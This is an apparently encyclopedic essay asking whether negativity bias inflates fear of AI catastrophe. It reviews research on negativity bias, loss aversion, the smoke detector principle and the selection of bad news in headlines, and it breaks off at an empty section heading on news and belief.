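# Negativity bias and the charge that it inflates fear of AI catastrophe

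## The claim that bad outweighs good, and the doubts about it

Negativity bias is the claimed general tendency to give bad things more weight than equally large good things. Two groups of psychologists put the idea into its present form in 2001, and popular writers on progress, including Steven Pinker, Matt Ridley and Hans Rosling, have used it to explain why people are gloomy about technology. Some critics now use it to explain the fear that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The view that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity is called AI doom, a term critics often use dismissively.

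The charge against AI doom is that the fear is largely a product of negativity bias and that people should discount it. It runs in four steps:

1. Bad things weigh more on people than equally large good things.
2. The extra weight is an error.
3. News feeds the error and inflates what people believe about danger.
4. Estimates of AI catastrophe are therefore too high.

The opening step is a claim about psychology, and a good deal hangs on what exactly it claims.

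### Four forms of the bias

In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), Rozin and Royzman proposed that humans and other animals give greater weight to bad events, objects and traits than to good ones, partly by inborn disposition and partly through experience. Their opening example is that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a good meal, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. They sorted the bias into four forms, which differ enough that evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

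Negative potency, the form of negativity bias most people have in mind, means that a bad event affects how a person feels more than a good event of the same objective size. Testing this requires a scale on which the two events are equal, and in practice that scale is nearly always money. The best-known case is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Rozin and Royzman also cite a study of American presidential elections in which economic downturns reduced the vote for the incumbent's party, while upturns had virtually no effect.

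Negativity dominance is the tendency to judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts, even after allowing for potency. Rozin and Royzman explain the difference with money. If losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good, that is potency. Suppose the two feelings match when the prize is raised to $150. Losing $100 and winning $150 should then cancel out, so if a person who gets both still feels bad, the remainder is dominance. These figures are only an illustration, and money is a poor test of the effect because most people gave the obvious answer, zero, when Rozin and Royzman asked for the net value of losing and gaining $100. The better evidence comes from judgments of character, where a bad trait drags down an otherwise good description. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four forms.

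According to the claim about gradients, as events come nearer in space or time, bad ones grow worse faster than good ones grow better. In the clearest study, from 1948, Brown measured how hard rats pulled toward food at the end of an alley and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had received electric shocks. The pull away from the shock rose more steeply as the rats got nearer. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for gradients "minimal", though they add a test of their own, in which people rated a good and a bad event due on the same day. People rated the pair as more negative when the events were due tomorrow than when they were a month away. If that pattern is general, it counts slightly against the charge that negativity bias inflates fear of AI catastrophe, because for many people AI is a distant mixture of promised benefits and feared disasters, and distance ought to make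 such a mixture look better.

Negative differentiation means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman listed 31 English words for kinds of pain and 14 for kinds of pleasure. Western lists of basic emotions also tend to contain more bad ones than good, although an ancient Hindu list has equal numbers of each.

Their most quotable number comes from a survey that asked a few hundred introductory psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save to be forgiven for killing one person. Each rescue had to happen on a separate occasion and put the murderer's own life at risk. The median answer was 25. The data are unpublished, and it isn't obvious that they show a bias. The belief that rescuing strangers does little to cancel a murder is a moral view about guilt, and plenty of people would still hold it after reflection.

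A smaller exercise has the same problem. Fourteen students imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All fourteen refused to press it, and the least anyone said would change their mind was 800 minutes of pleasure. But the pain and the pleasure go to different people, so the students may have refused only because they object to hurting one person for another's enjoyment. Neither exercise tests judgments of probability, which the charge is eventually about, since a student could demand 25 rescues for one murder and still estimate the murder rate accurately.

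Rozin and Royzman suggest that bad things dominate mixtures because of contagion. Germs multiply, so even the slightest contact can do severe harm, and nothing good has an obvious parallel to this. They think that wariness of germs may have spread to other parts of life, such as morality, so that a single vice seems to spoil a person's whole character. In laboratory tests, contact with a disliked person lowers the appeal of objects such as clothing more than contact with a liked person raises it. Contagion explains dominance quite well but hardly explains differentiation, and Rozin and Royzman doubt that any one theory covers everything they describe.

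### A hundred emails

The slogan that made the idea famous is the title of a separate article from the same year, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001). It argued that bad outweighs good as a general principle, across marriage, health, learning, emotion and many other areas. Baumeister and his colleagues could not run a systematic search because "good" and "bad" are useless as keywords. They wrote to the email list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, received roughly 100 replies, and used those as starting points for reviewing each field. They said openly that agreement across fields mattered more to them than the strength of the evidence within any single field.

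That is a sensible way to arrive at a hypothesis, but it is a weaker test than it looks. Agreement among many fields is impressive when each could have gone wrong in its own way, but much of the evidence here may have been selected in the same way, by what psychologists remembered and found worth mentioning. The review also gives no pooled estimate of how much stronger bad is than good, as a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) would have.

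Some of the better evidence comes from diary studies of ordinary days. Sheldon, Ryan and Reis (1996) found that a bad day lowered well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Nezlek and Gable (1999) followed people for three weeks and found that bad events had stronger effects than good ones on self-esteem, anxiety and every other measure of adjustment they used. David and colleagues (1997) found a more mixed result. Bad events affected bad moods about as much as good events affected good moods, but bad events also dampened good moods, while good events had no effect on bad moods.

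Baumeister and colleagues like these studies because a diary records all the day's events, which prevents researchers from picking a large bad event to compare with a small good one. But if the ordinary bad event is bigger than the ordinary good event, diaries will show bad events having the stronger effect even if people have no negativity bias.

The same problem is much worse in the most famous study in the review. In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed people who had won a lottery about a year earlier, people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. The winners were no happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims were significantly less happy. Baumeister and colleagues concede that there is no common scale for a lottery prize and paralysis, which weakens the apparent evidence that people adapt more readily to good fortune than to bad. Rozin and Royzman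 considered slower adaptation to bad events as a possible fifth form of the bias but set it aside, partly because they saw little evidence for it.

Later work also casts doubt on the 1978 study's finding about lottery winners. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major lottery event, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched controls, and the gain lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So the 1978 result may be roughly right about day-to-day happiness, but it is wrong to conclude from it that good luck has no lasting effect. The Swedish study didn't include accident victims, so it can't settle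 whether the effects of bad luck last longer.

Baumeister later presented the idea to general readers in *The Power of Bad* (2019), written with the journalist John Tierney. Its rule of thumb is that it takes four good things to overcome one bad thing. In an interview about the book, published as *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* (Farsides, 2020), the psychologist Tom Farsides pointed out that four cups of tea will not make up for an affair with one's partner's twin, and Baumeister agreed that the rule assumes goods and bads of comparable size. Tierney and Baumeister also argue in the book that journalists, politicians and others who benefit from spreading alarm exploit the bias. Tierney told Farsides that intellectuals since Malthus have made one mistaken prediction of doom after another, and he invites doomsayers to bet publicly against long-term trends such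 as rising life expectancy. This is a decent challenge to someone who expects gradual decline, but it is less useful against someone who expects extinction, because they could not collect their winnings if they were right.

### What does "stronger" mean?

The philosopher Corns (2018) makes the most thorough attack on the principle in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, arguing that "bad is stronger than good" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute it. Baumeister and colleagues define strength as causal impact, and then allow an effect to count as stronger if it is larger, more consistent, more multifaceted or more lasting. These criteria can conflict. A violent but brief shock, for example, has a larger effect than a mild but long disappointment, but a less lasting one.

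Worse, Corns argues, the review counts opposite results as support. In one place it treats bad information as stronger because people take longer over it and think it through more elaborately, and in another because people process it faster. Better memory for bad events counts as evidence of their power, but so does better memory for good events, on the grounds that people must have been working to suppress the bad ones. Corns's reading is fair here, since Baumeister and colleagues do call the mental processes that suppress unpleasant memories a testimonial to the power of bad experiences.

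The terms "good" and "bad" are also hard to apply. A colleague's detailed criticism of a draft is unpleasant to read but useful, so it is hard to classify as either. Even when the classification is clear, a researcher who finds that a bad event had a greater impact than a good one can always conclude that the bad event was bigger to begin with, in which case there is no bias to explain.

Corns then offers rival explanations for many of the findings:

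- **Information.** Learning that someone is a liar may tell an observer more than learning that the same person is kind. On this account a rare good trait, such as brilliance, should sometimes outweigh a common bad one, such as clumsiness.
- **Surprise.** People expect hugs from a partner and don't expect insults, so an insult makes the bigger impression.
- **Momentousness.** Baumeister and colleagues argue that trauma has no positive counterpart. But if there is nothing to compare it with, trauma is just a momentous event with large effects. Corns suspects that revelations and epiphanies might be counterparts anyway.

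If these explanations are right, and people attend to a bad report because it is more informative or less expected, their attention may be reasonable. That would somewhat weaken the first step of the charge that negativity bias inflates fear of AI catastrophe.

In the interview with Farsides, Baumeister replies partly that people can tell good from bad in less than half a second, whatever philosophers make of the definitions. He also points to experiments that match the good and bad outcomes in size. In one, children either received a marble for each correct answer or lost a marble for each wrong one. In others, people stand to gain or lose the same sum of money. He seems right about these experiments, since Corns's claim that no result could count either way is too sweeping when an experiment has a fixed scale and a single outcome. But this means the firm evidence is much narrower than the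 general claim that bad outweighs good. Corns herself allows for narrower hypotheses, such as that unpleasant states take up more attention than pleasant ones.

His other answer is that no genuine exceptions have turned up. He and his co-authors looked hard for them in 2001, because they would have made for a more interesting theory, and several researchers have since told him that they hoped to find one and never did. If the findings were flukes, he adds, there should be as many flukes in favour of good. That argument addresses pure chance, but not Corns's complaint about how reviewers classify results. A search for exceptions means little if reviewers can count a result in favour of good as further evidence of the power of bad.

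### Where good wins

There is also evidence for the opposite tendency, positivity bias, which includes using positive words more often than negative ones and rating neutral things as mildly good. Rozin and Royzman admit that they are in the "peculiar position" of describing a basic tendency while good evidence exists for its opposite.

Rozin and Royzman concede a good deal. They accept that memory favors the positive, citing a 1978 book by Matlin and Stang that reviewed well over 100 findings and found a positivity bias in most of them. The bias grew with the delay before recall. On language, researchers who compared more than 20 languages found that the word for "good" scored higher than the word for "bad" on frequency and breadth of use in every one. Rozin and Royzman found related habits in their own work on 17 languages. English speakers, for example, say "unhappy" but not "unsad", and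 they call the whole scale from happy to sad "happiness".

The most telling case concerns judgments of ability. Skowronski and Carlston (1992) found that dishonest acts outweigh honest ones when people judge someone's character, but that intelligent acts outweigh stupid ones when they judge someone's intelligence. A person who behaves brilliantly once and stupidly three times still comes across as intelligent. Baumeister and colleagues treat this as a case where something else overrides the power of bad. A simpler reading is that people give weight to whatever is rare and revealing. Only a clever person can act brilliantly, so a brilliant act reveals more than the kind of stupid moment anyone can have.

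### Bad, or merely unusual?

That reading has since become a full rival theory. In *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (March 2026), Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues accept that people generally put more mental effort into bad things than good ones, and they distinguish two explanations. On the valence-driven account (valence is how good or bad something is), bad things get more effort because they are bad. On the distinctiveness-driven account, people put more effort into whatever stands out, and bad things usually stand out because they are rarer and more varied than good ones.

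One plausible reason bad things vary more than good ones is that a quality can be bad by being either too low or too high. Comfortable temperatures all lie in one band and resemble each other, while dangerous ones lie on both sides of it, and freezing is very different from burning. A thing with several features may also be good only if all of them are, so a vicious dog is a bad pet even if its coat is soft. Research on words is consistent with this difference in variety. According to *Is good more alike than bad?*, a 2022 study of how people evaluate fictitious politicians, earlier experiments that mapped words by similarity found positive words more closely related to each other than negative ones.

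To compare the accounts, Freyer and colleagues wrote both into one mathematical model. A person meets a series of things, and the value of each is

V = P(survival with contact) − P(survival without contact).

A thing is good if V is above zero and bad if V is below it, and its potency is the absolute value of V. Effort lets the person approach what is good and avoid what is bad, so attending to bad things first isn't always the best policy. It makes sense in a park where dogs run loose and contact happens by default. But if every dog is on a lead, the person avoids the vicious ones without trying and may gain more by looking for a friendly one. Freyer and colleagues think much of the earlier literature rests on the unstated assumption that contact happens by default, as it does with loose dogs.

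The two accounts make different predictions when bad things are not more distinctive than good ones. If badness and distinctiveness are uncorrelated, the distinctiveness-driven account predicts no negativity bias. If good things are rarer and more varied, it predicts a bias toward the good, much as in the judgments of intelligence. The valence-driven account predicts a negativity bias in both cases. If the distinctiveness-driven account is right, an unheard-of benefit should hold people's attention as firmly as an unheard-of disaster, and those who make the charge cannot treat the pull of bad things as a constant to subtract from any frightening forecast.

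Freyer and colleagues propose to settle the matter with a video game. The player steers a spaceship left and right while objects fall from the top of the screen. The ship loses vitality whether it touches an object or misses it; an object is good if contact drains less than a miss and bad if it drains more. The experimenter decides how common each kind of object is, how much vitality contact with it drains, and whether it falls straight onto the ship or off to one side, so that badness, potency and rarity can vary separately. If players recognise harmful objects best in every version of the game, that would support the valence-driven account. If they recognise the unusual ones best, even to their own disadvantage, that would support the other account. The game is still a proposal. The paper works out what each account implies, and Freyer and colleagues say it offers no empirical support for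 either.

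## How much more losses weigh, and when the extra weight is a mistake

The cleanest tests of negativity bias are the money experiments on loss aversion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built loss aversion into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. In prospect theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and pay little attention to the total wealth it leaves them with. The value of an outcome x is

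v(x) = x^ρ for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss

The exponent ρ (rho) sets how quickly extra dollars lose their effect. At ρ = 1 the second hundred dollars matters as much as the first, and below 1 it matters less. The coefficient λ (lambda) multiplies losses only, so at λ = 2 losing $10 hurts twice as much as winning $10 pleases.

With ρ at 1, an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 is worth half of 10 minus half of 12λ, or 5 − 6λ. A person with λ = 1 values the bet at −$1, its average payoff, and a person with λ = 2 values it at −$7. Only someone with λ below about 0.83 accepts the bet. Such a person is loss tolerant, meaning that they weigh losses less than equal gains.

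A favourable bet shows more clearly why loss aversion can be an error. An even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth $2.50 on average, but someone with λ = 2 values it at −$2.50 and refuses. Refusing a hundred such bets gives up an expected $250 to avoid a roughly 2% chance of ending up behind. If all decisions were like this, the second step of the charge, that the extra weight is an error, would be right.

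For decades the standard figure for λ was 2.25, which comes from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford make choices over three one-hour sessions, and paid each of them $25 whatever they chose. For some questions, the students said how large a prize would make up for an even chance of losing a given sum. The median answer was $202 for a possible loss of $100, and $61 for a possible loss of $25. Across the students, the median λ was 2.25 and the median ρ was 0.88.

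### The dispute over lambda

The largest review of later work broadly supports the old figure. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.82 and 2.10. But a minority of very high estimates pulls the mean up. The median was 1.69 in a working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021).

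Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) used stricter criteria. They included only published experiments on bets that mixed gains with losses, and only those whose original data they could get. They fitted a single model to these data, and their 19 estimates averaged 1.31.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. A popular method offers an even chance of winning $100 or losing some amount, goes through losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, and infers λ from the point where the person starts refusing. Nearly all the room for error in this method is on the loss-averse side. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that someone who answered at random would get an average λ of 3.47.

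In their next test, only 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6 when most of the possible losses on the list were smaller than the $6 prize. When the losses ran from $4 to $8, evenly spread around the prize, 51% accepted the same bet and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies with 2,001 participants and symmetric lists in random order, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts, a weak effect (λ = 1.16) for losses averaging $40, and a clearer one (λ = 1.54) at $100.

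In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) replied that such bets are a poor test of the theory. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people can weight a 50% chance of losing differently from a 50% chance of winning. If a person gives the chance of winning a weight of 0.5 and the chance of losing a weight of 0.4, indifference to an even bet implies a λ of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Using a longer method that separates λ from these weights, they found λ values between 1.25 and 1.45 among 266 students in Rotterdam. The sums were hypothetical, and making them 200 times larger made little difference.

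Something called loss aversion probably does exist at small stakes. This supports the charge less than it may seem to, because a person who weights losses more heavily in one part of the formula and less heavily in another ends up treating gains and losses alike.

Gal and Rucker (2018) have a more basic objection, which the economics blogger Jason Collins reviews in *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019). They argue that inertia explains much of what looks like loss aversion, because turning down a bet or keeping an object one already owns usually means doing nothing. In one of their experiments, people who had received a pen or a chocolate bar tended to keep it when asked if they wanted to swap. When they had to choose actively between keeping and swapping, the object they had started with made little difference.

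Collins notes that the new wording may also have changed people's reference point, which would make the result consistent with loss aversion. He still thinks the objection works well against the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. He finds the evidence from risky bets somewhat better, but thinks it shows an effect that appears mostly when the stakes are material and refusing the bet is the default.

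Rozin and Royzman had conceded part of this in 2001. In their unpublished data, plain gains and losses of money did not reliably produce loss aversion, and they considered the endowment effect perhaps the most robust demonstration of it. This is a problem for the claim that a bad event outweighs an equal good one, because the endowment effect is also the demonstration that inertia explains best.

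### Half of Americans

The strongest evidence against a universal bias comes from people who are not students. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) measured loss aversion in representative samples totaling 3,000 Americans, with real money at stake. Their method chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so it can offer bad bets to people who seem willing to take them. It also initially assumes that each person is strongly loss averse (a λ of 2.3), which if anything biases it against finding loss tolerance.

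About half of the population was loss tolerant (57%, 47% and 55% in the three measurements). In comparable samples of University of Pittsburgh students, the figures were 32%, 22% and 16%. One of the questions was the bet worked through above, an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty percent of the representative sample accepted it, compared with 28% of the students. Nearly 40% of the representative sample accepted at least one even bet in which the possible loss was more than double the possible gain.

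Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results. Their average guess for the students, 31%, was almost exactly right. For the general population they guessed 30%, half the true figure. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the bet themselves, which may help explain why loss aversion has seemed so obvious to the people who study it.

A liking for gambling or a lack of attention doesn't seem to explain why so many respondents were loss tolerant. When there was nothing to lose, the same people were cautious. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Among the 90% who passed all three attention checks, 53% were still loss tolerant. Nor did people seem to treat the stake they received at the start as free money, since a model built on that assumption predicted their choices much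 worse. Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people gambled more, held more of their savings in stocks, had suffered more recent financial shocks and owned fewer financial assets. The survey can't show whether loss tolerance causes losses or whether people who lose a lot get used to losing.

Loss aversion was more common among people of high cognitive ability, as measured by nine reasoning questions. Of the bets that mixed a possible gain with a possible loss and were unfavourable on average, the top third accepted 35% and the bottom third 60%. But the top third also accepted fewer of the favourable ones, 65% against 74%, so better arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference. The top third mistakenly rejected more good bets than the bottom third, who mistakenly accepted more bad ones.

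These bets were for a few dollars, and larger stakes may well produce more loss aversion, as they did for Zeif and Yechiam. Even so, half the population shows the opposite tendency at small stakes, so loss aversion is not a general law that bad outweighs good. Anyone who attributes a particular person's fear of AI doom to loss aversion would first have to show that the person is loss averse, and the chance of that for a randomly chosen American is close to 50%. The highly educated people who write about AI risk are more likely to be loss averse, since about two thirds of the people in the sample who were most like students, those under 35 with a college education, were. But critics of AI doom also tend to be highly educated, so this gives no reason to discount one side more than the other.

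People can also pay more attention to losses without giving them more weight in a decision, so a person can find disaster stories gripping and still weigh them sensibly. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, describe an experiment that recorded how long 166 people spent looking at the possible gains and losses of each gamble. Ninety-four percent spent longer on the losses, but only about 40% made loss-averse choices.

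### When a loss really is bigger

Loss aversion looked foolish in the favourable bet above because the bet was small and repeated. When the stakes are larger, losing a sum can do more harm than winning the same sum does good. Lejarraga and Hertwig illustrate this with the standard theory of rational choice, in which each extra euro is worth less than the one before. If the usefulness of money is the square root of a person's total wealth, someone with €1,000 loses 1.62 units of usefulness from losing €100 and gains 1.54 from winning €100, so the loss is only about 5% larger. Someone with €100 loses 10 units and gains about 4.1. This person can weigh the loss 2.4 times as heavily as the gain without making a mistake, and that ratio is higher than Tversky and Kahneman's λ.

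A big enough loss can kill an animal, while no gain does it a comparable amount of good. Biologists who study foraging find that an animal with enough food to last the night should avoid gambling with it, but a starving animal should gamble because it will die if it takes the safe option. By the same reasoning, someone who needs €10,000 for urgent medical treatment may sensibly prefer a 10% chance of €10,000 to a certain €2,000.

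No later gain could repair the loss of human extinction, so giving it more weight than an equally striking benefit isn't obviously a bias. It also isn't obvious what an equally large benefit would be. The second step of the charge is therefore weakest for fears of this kind of event, which are the fears it is supposed to explain away.

### The smoke detector principle

Extra caution can also make sense when nobody knows whether the danger is real. Error management theory holds that when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the best policy produces more of the less harmful kind. The psychologists Haselton and Buss introduced it in 2000 to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They argued that a missed opportunity reduced a man's reproductive success more than a rejection did. Haselton and Nettle (2006) extended the idea to many other biases, some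 of them optimistic. The theory therefore predicts pessimism only where overlooking a danger does more harm than a false alarm.

Johnson (2013) gives the smoke alarm as an example from engineering. Manufacturers deliberately make alarms oversensitive because a missed fire can be fatal, while a false alarm is a nuisance. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applies the same reasoning to bodily defences such as vomiting, pain and panic, and calls it the smoke detector principle.

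To derive the rule behind it, suppose that an impala hears a noise behind a bush. If it flees, it loses C whether or not there is a lion, but avoids all the harm a lion would do. Staying means losing H if there is a lion and nothing if there isn't.

| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | C | C |
| Stay | H | 0 |

If the probability of a lion is p, staying costs pH on average and fleeing costs C. Fleeing is therefore better whenever pH is greater than C, or

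p > C/H

Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives the example of an impala that may be near a lion. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack is counted as a loss of 300,000, so the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. Of 1,000 flights exactly at that threshold, an average of 999 will be false alarms.

At the threshold the impala only breaks even, since it uses as much energy on a thousand flights as it would lose in the one attack they prevent. If each noise instead has a 1% chance of coming from a lion, the impala uses 300,000 kilocalories by fleeing from a thousand of them and loses an average of 3 million by ignoring them all. The impala that always runs is far better off, even though about 990 of its flights are unnecessary. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that at first he could not believe his own calculations.

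A long record of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that raising the alarm is a bad policy. It can be good evidence that the next alarm is probably false, but someone who accepts that can still have good reason to act on the alarm. The same applies when people answer a new fear about technology with a list of old fears that came to nothing.

The principle has limits that are easy to forget when the danger is frightening. The threshold rises with the resources a defence uses: if fleeing took 30,000 kilocalories, the impala should stay put unless the chance of a lion were above 10%. It also rises when the defence works badly. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) counts the reduction in harm, so if running only halved the damage from an attack, the original threshold would double to 0.2%. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) adds that the easier it is to tell a real danger from a harmless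 noise, the fewer false alarms an animal needs for the same degree of safety. The principle can justify a cheap precaution against AI catastrophe on a small probability, but it does not automatically justify expensive ones.

### Running without believing in the lion

McKay and Efferson objected in 2010 that when one error does more harm than the other, this justifies cautious action but does not, by itself, justify inflated belief. The impala in the example should run at a 1% chance of a lion, but it doesn't need to believe the chance is any higher. The rule already accounts for how bad a lion is through H, so raising p as well would count that twice.

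Double counting can make the impala flee when it should stay. Suppose the true chance of a lion is 0.05%. The impala then loses 150 kilocalories on average by staying and 300 by fleeing. If it inflates the chance tenfold, to 0.5%, it will flee and waste an average of 150 kilocalories each time.

Defenders of error management can reasonably reply that evolution may not have produced animals that can combine an accurate probability with a sense of how bad each mistake would be. If an impala could run only when a lion seemed more likely than not, it might do best by greatly overestimating the chance of a lion. But its belief would still be false. If people's fear of AI doom worked like this, it might lead them to sensible precautions, and the critics would still be right that their probabilities were too high.

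The evidence on loss aversion can't show that estimates of AI catastrophe are too high, as the charge claims. In prospect theory, λ multiplies the value of a loss but doesn't change the person's estimate of its probability. Participants in these experiments knew that the chance was one half because the experimenters told them. Two people could agree that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it, because one of them is more loss averse.

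A critic might turn instead to the part of prospect theory that deals with probability. In the 1992 experiment, people gave too much weight to small chances of both losses and gains. The median participant treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a certain loss of $14, and a 1% chance of winning $400 as equivalent to a certain gain of $12, though the expected loss or gain was only $4. If this pattern carries over from $400 to the fate of humanity, people will overreact to a slim chance of an AI utopia about as much as to a slim chance of extinction.

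## How bad news is selected, and what it does to beliefs about danger

Loss aversion doesn't change estimates of probability, so the charge that negativity bias inflates fear of AI catastrophe depends on something else raising them, usually said to be news. The usual explanation is that bad events make headlines more easily than good ones, readers click on the worst headlines, editors supply more of them, and the public comes to believe that the world is more dangerous than it is. The evidence for the early steps is fairly good, but the evidence about what people end up believing is weaker, especially for AI.

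### From event to headline

*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compares what Americans died of in 2023 with what the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News wrote about. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths from the 15 causes examined but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of New York Times coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. Coverage was similar across the three outlets, despite their different politics.

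This distortion is enormous, but negativity bias explains it poorly because everything on the list is a death. A murder makes news because it is unusual and comes with a story, whereas heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day. Freyer and colleagues' distinctiveness-driven account, in which people attend to whatever stands out, fits this pattern at least as well as the idea that bad things attract special attention.

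The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay on seven "laws" of pessimism, points out that progress is usually gradual while disasters are usually sudden. About 130,000 people a day escaped extreme poverty over 30 years, but they did so gradually, with no single event to report, whereas a house fire happens at a particular time and place. This difference tilts the news toward the bad, and would do so even if journalists and readers had no preference for bad news.

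Neither mechanism applies easily to AI doom. Selective reporting leads people to overestimate the murder rate because they hear about so many murders, but there have been no AI extinctions to overcount. A catastrophe that hasn't happened gives reporters no event to cover, so people who judge danger by the news might well underestimate the risk. News outlets can still repeat frightening predictions, and Boudry thinks the instinct that draws readers to disasters also leaves them spellbound by prophets of doom.

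### From headline to click

The best evidence on what readers choose comes from Upworthy, a website known for its viral headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them at random to different visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on records of 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks. Its main analysis covers the 12,448 experiments that compared different headlines, which had 2.8 million clicks.

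Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate, the share of people shown the headline who clicked on it, by 2.3% in relative terms. The average rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks from about 139 to about 142 per 10,000 people. Each extra positive word lowered the rate by 1.0%, or one or two clicks per 10,000.

These effects are small. In one test that Robertson and colleagues report, two headlines for the same story had click-through rates of 0.92% and 0.21%, so other features of a headline can matter far more than a single negative word. But an extra three clicks in 10,000 add up on a site with hundreds of millions of impressions, which gives editors a reason to prefer negative headlines. Even so, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines.

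The result for fear fits poorly with the charge. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing sadness, anger and fear would all attract clicks. Sadness did, the result for anger was inconclusive, and fear words slightly reduced clicks. Counting words is a crude way to measure fear, and they suggest that fear may do more to encourage sharing a story than reading it in private. But a headline about AI killing everyone is presumably frightening, and this experiment gives no reason to expect it to attract especially many clicks.

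In their correction to *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) warned that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomised. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a cache used to handle heavy traffic seems to have shown everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next, so a headline shown at noon could beat one shown at midnight whatever its wording. Matias (2024) reports that Robertson's team repeated its analysis without these tests and got nearly identical results.

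Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used the original data to reproduce both of the study's main results, that negative words in headlines attract clicks and positive words put readers off. But the study had used a dictionary to count positive and negative words, and a headline about a "beautiful lie" contains a positive word without being good news. When Reiss and Roggenkamp had two large language models judge the meaning of the headlines instead, negativity still attracted clicks but positivity no longer put readers off. In their *Response to Replication Report* (2025), Robertson and colleagues said the work gave them much greater confidence in their main conclusion, that negative language drives clicks. That conclusion looks solid for Upworthy, but the claim that good news repels readers looks weak.

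The effect of bad news also depends on whom it is about. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) returned to the Upworthy archive and found that negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about in-groups. Human extinction would be bad news for every group, so a story about reckless technology billionaires might attract more clicks, but it would draw on hostility more than on fear of AI.

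Evidence from outside Upworthy is mixed. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. They estimate that about 12.6% of posts were negative, and that these received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the rest, but about as many shares. Watson and colleagues, however, found that negative articles were shared more, in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024).

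The Facebook study didn't randomise anything, so its negative and non-negative posts were about different events. It also didn't measure reading, and people may click on a report of a fatal crash without wanting to "like" it. The study doesn't refute the Upworthy experiments, but it makes it hard to believe that negativity gets more engagement everywhere online.

### Bodily reactions

Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, showed BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries. They recorded each person's pulse and skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones.

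Individual reactions to negative news vary widely around the average. Warren (2019) explains in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market for happy stories* that many participants showed no change or a weaker reaction as a story became more negative, and that their country accounted for little of the difference. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) report in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* that the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries.

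Dubèl and colleagues repeated the experiment with 97 people in the Netherlands and four of the original clips. The effect was in the same direction but less than half as large, and was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the original result. Participants frowned more at the negative clips, about a burning town and food shortages in Niger, but said the positive ones, about gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old film-maker, were more arousing.

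On average, people probably react slightly more strongly to bad news than to good news, but this tendency varies too much to assume that a particular person who worries about AI has it.

### From news to belief

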